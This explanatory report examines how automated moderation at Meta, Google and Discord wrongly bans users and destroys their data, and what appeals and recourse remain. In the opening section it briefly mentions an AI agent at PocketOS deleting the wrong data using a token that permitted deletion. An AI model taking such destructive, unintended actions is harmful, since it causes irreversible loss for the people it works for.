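# Recourse when automated systems irreversibly destroy users' accounts and assets

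## What makes the loss of an account or of data irreversible?

A company that provides an online account stores the user's messages, photos and contacts on its own computers and gives access to anyone who can prove they own the account, usually with a password. The company can also close the account and delete the data. Large providers have too many users for staff to make every such decision, so software makes many of them, and some of these decisions affect people who broke no rules. People now also lose data through AI software they use themselves.

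Recourse means the notice, reasons, appeal, restoration and compensation available to a person after a harmful automated decision. How much these help depends on whether anyone can still undo the loss. An action is irreversible if its effect cannot be undone, or can be undone only too late or at a cost the affected person cannot bear.

### Two routes to loss

The older way to lose an account is for the provider to close it. Meta says in its *Account Integrity* policy that it uses "a combination of automated and manual systems" to restrict and remove accounts. It may also act against the owner's other accounts, Pages and groups, and the tools a business uses to buy advertising. A person can therefore lose much more from a single finding than the account where the violation supposedly took place.

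A suspension is a block with a planned end, or one that the user can still appeal. A permanent ban closes the account with no planned end, and its contents are usually then deleted. Either is wrongful if the user did not break the rule that the company cited. Many bans are justified. For example, the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the permanent ban of an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. This was the first ruling on a closed account by the Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions.

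The newer way to lose an account or data is through software that works for the user. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks itself, by running commands or calling other software. It often needs an access token, a digital key that lets a program take certain actions on an account or service. A token may permit only reading files, or deleting them as well. When an agent deletes the wrong thing, as one did at the software company PocketOS, the service receives a valid token and a well-formed command, so it will normally treat the deletion as the user's own.

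A company that bans a user usually still has the data, at least for a while, but blocks the user's access to it. When an agent deletes data by mistake, the user can still sign in but the data is missing, and there is no ruling to contest because nobody has accused the user of anything.

### What an account holds, and on what terms

Many people keep years of photos and family connections on Facebook, and some run businesses or community pages there, according to InvestigateTV's *Facebook account disabled?* (2026). Cindy Soler, who spoke to the programme, had been a member for 17 years when Facebook permanently disabled her account.

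A person whose Google account is disabled may also lose their usual way into services that Google does not run. According to Google's help page *Your account is disabled*, they can no longer sign in to Google services or use Sign in with Google, the button that lets people log in to other websites with a Google account instead of a separate password.

Accounts hold purchases too. Meta's *Why we may ask for permission to use your info*, a notice about consent for users in certain age ranges, says that deleting a Meta account removes things that include followers, apps and in-app purchases. Microsoft says that owners who reopen a closed account in time get back their subscriptions, reward points, Xbox player name and score, and purchased content, among other things.

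Losing an account can also mean losing income. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its submission requirements for its 2026 case, most of them from users who did not understand why Meta had closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many had lost personal and business contacts and followers, and they described harm to their finances and mental health. Because the commenters chose to write in and told their own side, their comments are good evidence of the kinds of loss that occur but not of how often they occur.

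Very little of an account belongs to the user in the way a physical possession does. Under Meta's *Terms of Service*, users keep the copyright in what they post and grant Meta a licence to store, copy and show it. In return, Meta gives them permission to use the service, which it can suspend or end, and they may not transfer the account without Meta's consent. A banned user still owns the copyright in a photo and may publish it anywhere, but that right is no help if the only copy is on Meta's computers. Users have even weaker rights over purchases. Under Meta's Asia-Pacific store terms, avatars and the items bought for them remain the property of Meta or its licensors, and Meta may make them unavailable after purchase where it reasonably needs to protect its legitimate interests.

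Meta also bars anyone whose account it has disabled for a violation from opening a new one without permission, and says that permission would not imply that the ban was wrong. Some commenters told the Oversight Board that they had opened a new account solely to subscribe to Meta Verified, a paid service that includes access to support staff. They said they got no useful help, and some said that Meta then closed the new account for evading the ban.

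### From suspension to the last backup

The loss of an account can become permanent in stages. When Facebook first blocks an account, other people can no longer see the profile and the owner loses access. According to Fox News' *Meta launches community notes for Facebook to replace fact-checking*, the owner then usually has 180 days to appeal, though the period can vary by region. If the owner doesn't appeal or the appeal fails, Meta permanently disables the account and accepts no further requests for review.

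A user has at most 180 days to appeal, and a rejection ends the matter at once. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a user whom Instagram turned down by email within minutes. The word "suspension" can also mislead, because it suggests that the account will come back by itself when the 180 days are over. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules; it blocks them from broadcasting live for a set time, and the next penalty is permanent closure. On that description, a "suspended" Instagram account will close permanently unless an appeal succeeds.

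The owner of a disabled Google account can sign in, read an explanation and start an appeal. For some violations, Google considers at most two appeals, and a Google reviewer looks at the second along with any new information. If no appeal succeeds and the owner takes no further action, Google permanently disables the account and considers it for deletion. Google's help page lists no deadline for appeals or date for deletion.

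During this stage the owner may still be able to rescue the contents. Google sometimes lets the owner of a disabled account download its data, but it may refuse for certain violations, including child sexual abuse material. Because the refusal is based on the accusation, someone the software has wrongly accused can lose the download as well as the account. *What can I do if I’ve been locked out*, from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, lists a mistaken finding of such material as a common reason for a lockout, and many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board said that this had happened to them.

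Services usually delete data in two steps. They immediately hide it but keep it recoverable for a fixed time, which is called a soft delete, and then erase it. Even after data has gone from the live service, it can remain in backups, the separate copies a company keeps to rebuild its systems after a fault or disaster. Google hides deleted data at once and takes about two months to erase it, which often includes a recovery period of up to a month. Copies can stay in its encrypted backups for up to six months. Meta's terms allow it up to 90 days to delete data from the live service and up to another 90 to delete it from backups. The monitoring service ConductAtlas reports this clause in *Content Deletion Timeline and Retention Carve-Outs*, using a copy of the terms from 11 September 2026.

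| Stage | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal against closure | Usually within 180 days on Facebook | No deadline on the help page; at most two appeals for some violations |
| Recovery after a user's own deletion | 30 days for content in the trash | Often up to a month |
| Erasure from the live service | Up to 90 days | About two months, including any recovery period |
| Expiry of backups | Up to another 90 days | Up to six months |

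The lower rows need care, because Google wrote its periods for deletions that users make themselves. Meta's 90 days start when it begins to delete an account, and a banned user cannot work out that date from the clause. If Meta began on the day an unused appeal period ran out, the content could remain on the live service until day 270 and in backups until day 360. Meta commits to deleting the content within these periods, subject to exceptions, but not to keeping it that long, so a banned user who counts on the full period is taking a risk.

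Meta makes exceptions and may keep content longer to investigate violations, preserve evidence or comply with an official request, so the company can still hold data long after its owner has lost all access to it. Backups are also of limited use to the owner, because the company keeps them to repair its own systems and gives users no way to restore a single album from them.

When a user's agent deletes something, the service treats the command as the user's, so the recovery period for users' own deletions applies. Microsoft, for example, allows 30 or 60 days to reopen an account that its owner has closed. Such a period protects the user only if the agent's token does not also allow the agent to empty the trash or erase the backups.

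### Degrees of irreversibility

Engineers have formal ways of classifying an agent's actions by how reversible they are. For someone who has lost data, three broader categories are enough: the data no longer exists, it exists but someone is withholding it, or it comes back too late.

A decision in the user's favour cannot restore data that no longer exists, though other people sometimes still have parts of it. Deleting a sent email does not remove the recipient's copy, as Google points out, and photos in a shared Facebook album may stay visible to its other members. Encryption can cause much the same loss even when the data still exists. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' own devices can unscramble the messages, so a platform that wants to help is unlikely to have a readable copy, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner warns.

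Withheld data differs from erased data because whoever holds it could still return it. KQED's 2020 report *Facebook Deleted Your Account?* follows Rheba Estante, a Californian who lost her account when Facebook removed a group that she helped to run. She also lost access to 13 years of photos, many of them her only copies, including pictures of her dead grandmother. She wrote to customer support, looked up executives on LinkedIn, opened a dispute with a privacy firm that worked for Facebook and sent copies of her passport and driving licence. Months later she still did not have the photos. She did not much mind losing the account and wanted only to download the pictures, which is simple for anyone whose account is still open. Facebook did not respond to KQED, so it remained unclear whether the photos still existed. Users often cannot tell whether their data has been withheld or erased, and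 withheld data can be erased while an appeal is pending.

In some countries, a person can request their data without regaining the account. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner advises New Zealanders that they may still request their personal information after a suspension. If the platform does not provide it, they may complain to the Office once they have complained to the platform. The Office will not investigate the ban itself.

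An irreversible loss is hardest to see when the data is restored too late, because the user appears to have won. If a shop that gets its orders through Instagram messages loses its account in early December and Meta restores everything in February, the Christmas orders have still gone elsewhere and the rent has still fallen due. New Zealand's business ministry has set up an email address for small firms in this position. Restoration can also be incomplete. CHOICE, an Australian consumer organisation, reports that Micki Websdane appealed after Facebook suspended her for 180 days. She was relieved when she logged back on a day later, but CHOICE heads that part of her story "Account reinstated, but not really".

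A delay that merely inconveniences one person can put another out of business. A company that checks only whether its own servers can restore the data will miss this difference.

### What remains of recourse

Notice means telling the user what has happened, and giving reasons means naming the rule and the facts behind the decision. A platform can do both even after the data is gone, since it needs only a record of the decision and a way to reach the person outside the closed account. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision*, another copy of its 2026 ruling, includes among its principles for platforms access to reasons and appeals for users who can no longer get in, for example through a status page. A warning before the block gives the user a chance to download everything, which may no longer be possible if the message comes afterwards.

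An appeal is most useful while the company is withholding the data, because a successful one can restore both the account and its contents. Once the data is gone, a successful appeal can still clear the user's name and reopen the service, but the account will be empty. If the data is returned too late, the appeal can't provide any further remedy. A user whose own agent made the mistake has no decision to appeal. They can only ask the service for help with recovery, and must rely on the agent's logs to learn what happened and why.

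Restoration, the return of the account and its contents, can be complete for withheld data but is at best partial for erased data, and it cannot by itself make up for the trade that a business lost in the meantime. Compensation, a payment for the loss, is therefore the only part of recourse that can make up for a destroyed archive or a missed season, and it can be very hard to get. When Estante looked for a lawyer in 2020, the California attorney general's office told KQED that the state's two consumer privacy laws did not prohibit companies from deleting data or disabling accounts, and did not allow consumers to sue a business for ignoring their requests. Roger Ford, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, explained that American law shields companies that take down bad content from being sued over their errors, so they have little legal incentive to make those errors easy to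 fix.

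## How does an automated system ban the wrong person?

In an automated ban, software flags something, such as an image or a suspicious login, and a rule then turns that flag into a penalty. The software may flag something harmless. It may also correctly flag a forbidden act by an intruder, and the platform then punishes the account's owner.

### Matching known images

The most direct check compares each upload with images that people have already confirmed to be illegal, many of which show child sexual abuse. Software computes a fingerprint, a short string of digits, from each confirmed image and looks for the same fingerprint among new uploads. The platform therefore does not need to store the illegal images.

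Changing a single pixel is enough to escape detection by an exact fingerprint, so platforms also use similarity matching, which tolerates small differences. In one simple method, software shrinks a picture to 64 grey squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others. Two pictures match if their 64 digits differ in only a few places. Allowing more differences catches more edited copies, but it also flags more harmless pictures that happen to have a similar pattern of light and dark.

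In 2026 this kind of matching went wrong at Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. Discord banned users who had posted chessboards, game textures and screenshots of Minecraft inventories. These images are all grids, and they may have matched because grids look much alike in a coarse pattern of light and dark. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the company's explanation. Discord expects false matches, so its staff review each one, and in the meantime the software should only pause the user's uploads. A bug made the software ban the account instead and kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the user.

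According to Discord, its reviewers made the right decision, but it had no effect. The company counted about 8,200 such bans between May and early July 2026 and another 200 over a single weekend, though its chief technology officer put the larger figure at about 8,000. That is roughly one in 24,000 of the more than 200 million monthly users reported in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. Discord said it had lifted all the bans, but X users disputed this in a note attached to its post. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) also reports one user's claim that Discord permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot. The claim is consistent with Discord's explanation, but the user is the only source for the wording of the accusation.

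In another wave of false bans on Discord, a harmless announcement in the game Marvel Rivals set off the service's child safety filters, according to TechIssuesToday. Discord gave the banned users three months of its paid subscription.

### Classifiers for new material

Matching finds only images that someone has already catalogued, so platforms check new material with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely an item is to break a rule. In the process that the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes, the platform removes items that score above one cut-off, leaves up those below a lower one and sends the rest to staff. Lowering the cut-off for removal catches more abuse but also removes more innocent posts.

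A better classifier would not remove every error, because the same picture can be innocent or criminal depending on why someone took it. Kashmir Hill reported the best-known case in the New York Times in 2022. A father in San Francisco, whom the article calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted to see them before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google. Two days later Google disabled his account, and he lost his email, contacts, photos and the phone number he had through Google's mobile service.

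Google also reported Mark. The San Francisco police investigated and concluded that no crime had taken place, but Google still refused to restore his account. This case is unusual among these because a police finding supports the user's claim of innocence. The software had correctly detected a child's genitals in the photos. Google said that its staff check such flags before reporting them, so a person had probably looked at the photos too, without knowing about the nurse's request.

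### Signals of hijacking and fraud

Other systems monitor how someone uses an account. A login from a new country, a burst of messages or many accounts on one device can be signs of a thief or spammer. People who travel, buy a new phone or return to an old account can produce some of the same signals.

On 28 November 2026, a developer who posts as Noah shared a screenshot of his disabled Google account, which millions of people saw. He said Google had banned him while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, its AI coding tool. Many developers concluded that using Google's AI tools could cost them their email. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension a mistake unrelated to AI usage. Automated systems that look for hijacking and abuse had produced a false positive. Google's chief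 executive, Sundar Pichai, also blamed automated security signals (IANS, *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity*, 2026).

The cause of the false positive is less certain. Noah later said that he triggered Google's fraud detection by activating a trial after leaving the account unused for a long time. Faisal (2026), in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*, writes that Google confirmed this, but in the parts of its statement that Sharma quotes, Google confirms only the false positive and the kind of system that produced it.

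In its notice, Google had instead told Noah that someone appeared to have created or used the account alongside several others to break its policies, and that a bot might have created it. From 24 October 2027, Google would consider deleting the account. A user in that position has to show that the account is genuine, whereas a hijacking victim has to prove who they are. Google now plans to let many more users resolve such suspensions themselves with a code sent to their phone.

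An owner can be banned even when hackers really did take over the account. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. If the hackers posted such material, the account did break Meta's rules, but Meta held the wrong person responsible. Even then, a more accurate image classifier would not have prevented the mistake. Meta would have had to connect the posts with signs of a break-in, such as a new device or a recent password change.

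### Strikes and immediate bans

Once a platform decides that a post broke a rule, it must choose a penalty. Many platforms record each violation as a strike and close the account when the strikes reach a limit. Discord has added a system of warnings. In Platformer's *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users*, its policy director, Savannah Badalich, described the system as a way to give people who had a bad day a chance to change.

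Vaishnavi Jayakumar, a former Instagram safety executive, testified in a lawsuit brought by American school districts that an account could collect 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before Meta suspended it at the 17th. She called this a very high threshold by industry standards, according to The Verge, and the districts' lawyers say internal documents confirm the threshold.

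Strikes also protect innocent users well against occasional software errors, but poorly against consistent ones. If false flags fell at random on one user in 10,000, two would fall on the same person only once in 100 million. In practice, they do not fall at random. Someone who posts a chess problem every morning will set off the same fault every morning, and can reach the limit without breaking a rule.

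For the most serious violations, platforms may close an account over a single finding. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, told CTV News that Instagram disabled his business account without warning for alleged child sexual exploitation, and that his last post had been about DJing. An immediate ban makes sense if the finding is right, because it denies a child abuser further chances. But it also means that one error is enough to ban an innocent person for child sexual exploitation. Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, acknowledged in 2022 that wrongly flagging someone for child sexual abuse could be "life-changing", The Verge reported.

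### How one flag spreads

Platforms extend bans to an owner's other accounts so that an abuser who loses one can't carry on from another. A mistaken ban spreads the same way. Michelle DeMelo, who runs digital marketing businesses from Niagara Falls, told the BBC that when her personal Instagram account was suspended, all her linked pages were suspended too. Meta restored them a day after the BBC asked about her. *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (Muffett, 2025) reproduces another BBC report, in which a man from Aberdeen lost Facebook and Messenger as well as Instagram.

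A ban may even reach people the platform has not accused of anything. Hoodline's *Maryland Users Say Meta AI Wrongly Disabled Instagram Accounts* (2026) tells one such story from the family's side. Jenny Buschmann, a mother in Maryland, says Meta's software flagged her teenage daughter's Instagram account for child exploitation, and that by morning the family's linked Instagram and Facebook accounts were permanently disabled.

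Attackers can exploit links between accounts. Some Facebook users say an intruder linked an Instagram account they had never seen to their Facebook account and used it to post forbidden material. They say Meta then disabled both accounts and blamed them for the posts.

A frozen payments account can also cut off a user's income. During the argument over Noah's suspension, the developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his Android phone. By his account, the freeze stopped his AdSense account, through which Google pays people for showing advertisements, and that in turn suspended his channel from the programme that gives YouTube creators a share of advertising income. Google's public statement dealt with Noah's case, and a Google employee said only that he had contacted Andersen directly. Andersen did not say that he had lost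 his whole Google account, although many people who repeated the story believed that he had.

Two days after Noah's post went viral, Google changed the terms for Antigravity. Google now promises that a user who breaks the tool's rules will lose access only to the tool, not to the rest of their Google account, as Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*. The change would not have helped Noah, because Google's security systems had locked his entire account for a different reason.

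A wrongful ban could also start with information from another company. Through Lantern, a programme of the industry group Tech Coalition, companies tell one another about accounts and behaviour that may endanger children. Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) reports that participants had shared more than 2 million signals by the end of 2025 and that these had supported over 350,000 enforcement actions. Each company is supposed to investigate for itself before it acts. A careful investigation should stop one company's mistake from spreading, but a hurried check could turn one wrongful ban into several.

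### Why a rare error still produces many wrongful bans

Even a very accurate detector will ban many innocent people if it checks enough accounts. Consider a hypothetical platform with 1 billion accounts, of which 0.1%, or 1 million, are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. If the platform bans every flagged account, it will ban 99,900 innocent ones.

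| Invented example | Banned | Not banned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abusive accounts | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 99,900 | 998,900,100 |

The platform bans 1,049,900 accounts, and 99,900 of them, about 9.5%, belong to innocent people, even though the detector leaves 99.99% of innocent users alone. A company could truthfully advertise the 99.99% figure, but the 9.5% figure is more useful for judging how likely a particular banned user is to be guilty.

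The general formula uses three quantities: *p*, the share of accounts that are abusive; *s*, the share of abusive accounts that the detector catches; and *f*, the share of innocent accounts that it flags.

share of bans that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The share of bans that are wrong depends heavily on how common abuse is. If only 0.01% of accounts were abusive, the same detector would make 95,000 correct bans and 99,990 wrong ones, so more than half would be mistakes. Wrong bans are a particular danger with rare and serious offences, where a platform is also most inclined to ban at once. Reducing false flags greatly lowers the share of wrong bans. With abuse back at 0.1% and a detector that wrongly flagged only one innocent account in 100,000, it would be about 1%.

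In the example, the platform tests each account once. Real systems check uploads continually, so active users run a greater risk. If software wrongly flags one harmless photo in a million, and its errors are independent, someone who uploads 1,000 photos has about a 0.1% chance of at least one false flag. That is ten times the rate in the example, even though the error rate per photo is a hundred times lower.

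### The wave of bans at Meta

Since spring 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users have complained that Meta banned them by mistake, often for child sexual exploitation. By August 2025, tens of thousands had complained and more than 500 had contacted the BBC, according to its *Angry, confused and worried about police*. A petition over the bans had more than 36,000 signatures by then and more than 60,000 by July 2026. Boston 25 News' *Back in Business* reports that the Massachusetts attorney general's office has confirmed a rise in complaints about lockouts.

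Meta's accusations varied. It cited "account integrity" when it banned Yassmine Boussihmed, who sells dresses in Eindhoven, and its cybersecurity rules when it shut out Duncan Edmonstone, a man with advanced lung cancer who relied on private support groups on Facebook. It accused Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business in Portugal had nearly a million followers, of fraud and deception. A 21-year-old Texan whom the BBC calls Lucia got the child exploitation notice. She wondered whether the cause was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops, but Meta did not tell her which post had broken the rule.

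Meta has admitted that some of these bans were mistakes. It acknowledged in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned Facebook groups, and it frequently reversed individual bans after the BBC asked about them. It apologized to one former teacher in London and told him he had done nothing wrong, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions. However, Meta denies a wider problem. Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* cites a Guardian report in which the company said that incorrect suspensions had not increased.

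Neither the number of complaints nor the comments sent to the Oversight Board can show how often Meta removes accounts by mistake. Meta removes so many accounts that even a small error rate would explain tens of thousands of genuine grievances. It says that in 2025 it automatically removed more than 4 million accounts that had shown potentially suspicious activity related to children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, 40,000 people would have lost an account under that suspicion in one year. Meta gives no error rate alongside the 4 million, so the 1% is only an illustration.

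The cause is uncertain too. Many users blame new AI, and The Daily Wire links the start of the wave to AI moderation models that Meta reportedly introduced around May 2025. But Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about in 2026. He was defending the newer AI, but he still attributed those bans to Meta's own tools. Staff may also have contributed. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the London teacher's case and upheld the ban weeks before Meta apologised to him.

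There may also be several waves of bans with different causes. In May 2026 Meta used AI to look for underage users and fake accounts and caught legitimate ones too, especially in Taiwan, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI-Driven Account Purge Causes Mass Suspensions and Follower Losses* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence on its own. In Germany, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in October that Meta was still banning organisations and individuals without clear reasons. Critics there accuse Meta of censorship because the bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. This pattern could come from deliberate policy, a biased classifier or opponents mass-reporting the accounts, and users who never learn why they were banned cannot tell which.

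### The case for acting fast

Platforms have strong reasons to let software act before a person reviews the case. Meta, which has about 3.5 billion users, says it removed 13 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the last three months of 2025 and found over 96% of them before anyone reported them. If it had waited for reports, more people would have seen and copied the images. In a December 2026 post, Meta says it worked with law enforcement to remove over 1.8 million accounts suspected of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) in three months. Victims of sextortion may be under pressure as soon as the first threat arrives.

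These figures measure how much enforcement takes place, not how accurate it is, because they include accounts removed by mistake. But they make it hard to argue that staff could examine every case first. It is also hard to argue this for suspected hijackings, because a thief who controls an email account can quickly reset the passwords of many other accounts. Google compares its security systems to a bank's monitoring for fraudulent access.

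Banks usually block a suspicious payment and then ask the customer about it. The need for speed justifies a fast block, but it is a much weaker argument for permanently closing an account or deleting its contents. YouTube takes a similar approach to channels that may have been hijacked. It pauses uploads, live streams and changes to thumbnails and playlists, and may make recent videos private (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube halts uploads on suspected hacked channels, typically for 24 hours*). A review typically takes about 24 hours, and if it confirms the hijacking, the limits stay until the owner has secured the account again.

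A platform has to take suspected child abuse material out of circulation immediately, but it can do this by hiding the image and blocking further uploads while someone checks. Discord had designed its system to work this way. If the software had worked as intended, the roughly 8,400 people it banned would only have temporarily lost the ability to upload.

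## What happens when a banned user appeals to the company?

In an internal appeal, the user asks the company to reconsider its decision. The account is already blocked by then, so the delay from a slow, careful review mainly harms the locked-out user. Even so, many users say they were refused within minutes.

### What the notice says

In March 2026, Meta notified Camille Hanson, an English teacher in Portugal, that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. Meta never told her which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (2026) made her case widely known in July.

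On 24 September 2026, Meta shut down the 20-year-old Facebook account of Jasmine Ault, who works in marketing in Toronto, along with an Instagram account from 2011 and another she kept for her dog. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). Ault had not posted on Facebook in years. She suspects a hacker, because she found a record of suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban and Meta had linked her phone number to someone in India. Meta has not publicly confirmed or denied this.

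A vague notice makes an appeal hard to argue. Hanson could at least have offered proof that she runs a real teaching business, but Ault did not know whether to explain an old photo or prove that a stranger had used her account, which require different evidence.

Some users first learn of a ban from someone other than the company. Laetitia Van Ruymbeke, also from Toronto, had used her Instagram account for 16 years. In CP24's *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn’t know why* (2026), she says she found out about the ban when her sister texted to ask whether she had deleted the account.

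### The form and the answer

Hanson started her appeal by clicking a button in the notice. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and said it would permanently delete all her information. It told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

Ault got her answer much faster. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays a CBC News report that she stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal and, within minutes of submitting the request, learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. A chatbot told her the review had failed. Instagram told Talon Doak, the Calgary DJ, to expect an answer in one or two days, but he told CTV News that he had still heard nothing after about 130 days.

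A banned user usually cannot tell whether a person or software reviewed the appeal, because the company does not disclose this in the refusal. A decision that arrives within minutes probably came from software, but a moderator can also glance at a picture and reject an appeal in seconds. A week's wait doesn't prove that a person read the appeal, and a chatbot that delivers a refusal may only be passing on a decision made elsewhere.

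An appeal also depends on what the reviewer can see. One comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* complained that Meta's appeal form has no space for a written explanation. Without such a space, a parent cannot explain that a nurse asked for a photo, and a hacking victim cannot point to a strange login. The reviewer then has only the evidence that led to the ban. The Oversight Board warned in June 2026 that appeals do not work if a company puts the same inputs through the same automated process and expects a different result.

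Suppose everyone banned by the invented platform with 1 billion accounts appeals, including the 99,900 innocent users. If the platform reruns the same detector on the same material, it will normally get the same answer and clear none of the innocent users. If it uses a separate check that recognises nine in ten innocent users, it will clear 89,910 and leave 9,990 wrongly banned.

Staff could carry out that check at a modest cost. At five minutes per appeal, about 1.05 million appeals would take 50 people a year, if each worked 1,750 hours. Real cases can take much longer, and spammers can file appeals in bulk. But a platform with too many uploads for staff to check may still be able to have them check every appeal of an account closure.

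### Who decides an appeal at Meta?

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and help users. Over the next few years, it plans to introduce enforcement systems that have consistently done better than its current methods, and to rely less on outside contractors. It says that people will "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

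The Next Web reported that Meta said it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. Meta's announcement does not go that far on closed accounts, saying only that new tools will improve its methods for appealing mistakes.

However, Meta's promise that people play a "key role" is vague. It could mean that an employee reads every appeal against a closed account and can reverse the ban, or that employees design the software, check samples of its work and decide a few difficult cases themselves. Only the first would give every user human review, which requires a person with the evidence, time and authority to change the outcome.

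Events since March make the first reading harder to believe. Meta laid off thousands of employees, including some who did this work. Several who remained told the Guardian in November that the cuts had hit content reviewers, and one described "skeleton teams", some of which had at times shrunk by half or two-thirds. That employee went to raise problems with a particular team and found that the whole team was gone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). The employees are anonymous, and their remarks are about moderation in general, so the remarks do not show who reads appeals.

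Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that the company's newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. In March the company reported larger gains in moderating adult sexual solicitation, saying its AI caught twice as much as the review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%.

These results are for finding violations, which is a different task from reviewing appeals. If staff made 100 mistakes, 13% fewer would still leave 87, and the people affected would need someone to notice the error. Software that is more accurate overall can still repeat its mistakes when it reviews a case again.

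Meta's other published error rates, both quoted by SmarterArticles, are easy to misread because one is a share of removals and the other is a share of all content. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in January 2025 that one or two in every ten of its content removals the previous month may have been mistakes. More recently, Meta has put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the content produced in a quarter. Both figures could describe the same performance, since a platform that removed 1% of all posts and was wrong about one removal in ten would have wrongly removed 0.1% of posts. Neither figure gives the share of account closures that are mistaken, or how many of those mistakes an appeal corrects.

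### Trying to reach a person

A user who has lost an appeal can still try customer support. In March, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. It is available at all hours and typically replies in under five seconds. On Facebook, it can reset a password, change privacy and profile settings, report a scam, and help users see why Meta removed their content and how to appeal.

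Meta does not list reopening a disabled account among its assistant's tasks. The company had started to offer the assistant to people who could not log in, at first for selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta says that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience, but this figure combines people who wanted to change a setting with those who had lost an account. Giving the assistant more power over accounts would be risky, since hackers used Meta's support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May.

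Ault could reach only chatbots. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, expecting it to connect her with a person. According to CBC News, she got another chatbot, which closed her ticket and told her she had reached her limit of support interactions.

Other subscribers reached support agents, though a human agent is of little help without the power to reopen an account. During the wave of bans in 2025, these subscribers told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that agents were dismissive and closed their chats.

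Some users try other ways to get back in. Athenia Rodney of JuneteenthNY sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked. A user group called People Over Platforms offers an account recovery service, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times investigation. One reader wrote to AARP that she had been advised to sign up again with another email address. Meta forbids banned users from doing this without its permission, so she could lose the new account too.

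### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a closed account

Users cannot appeal a ban to the Oversight Board themselves, because its rules give it no authority to hear their appeals about accounts. Meta referred the case that led to the Board's ruling of 4 June 2026, and the Board treated the case as a pilot.

The ban was clearly justified. The journalist whose face the user had marked with a bullseye complained to people she knew at Meta, who twice passed her complaint on to internal teams. In the first review, Meta removed only a post that insulted her sexually. In the second, it found the threats and permanently disabled the account, even though the account was just short of the strikes needed for automatic closure. The Board agreed that the threats justified this.

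The Board was much more critical of Meta's rules. Meta can close an account for a single very serious violation or for an accumulation of strikes, but users have to consult several pages to work this out, and the pages are not always consistent. According to one page, a 30-day restriction on posting may follow five strikes; according to another, ten. The Board also found that Meta does not publish all the restrictions it applies to Instagram accounts before closing them.

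The Board also criticised the lack of temporary suspensions on Instagram. The only intermediate penalty is a ban on live broadcasting, a feature open only to users with more than 1,000 followers, many of whom never use it. Meta had imposed this penalty on the man in the case ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but he kept breaking the rules. The Board suggested that blocking him from posting would have been more likely to change his behaviour.

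On appeals, the Board relied mainly on the more than 750 public comments. Many commenters said they could not appeal, and others said Meta rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these experiences anecdotal. The case could not test them, because the banned man was guilty and had neither appealed to the Board nor made a statement to it. A case in which Meta banned an innocent user and then rejected the appeal would be a better test.

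The ruling sets out principles for the whole industry but makes no formal recommendations to Meta. The Board expects to make them in later account cases. According to a summary of Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026), Board member Michael McConnell wrote in July that users often cannot appeal or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable". The summary also includes Meta's statement that it would respond in two months, but does not specify what it would respond to.

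### Accounts that come back after publicity

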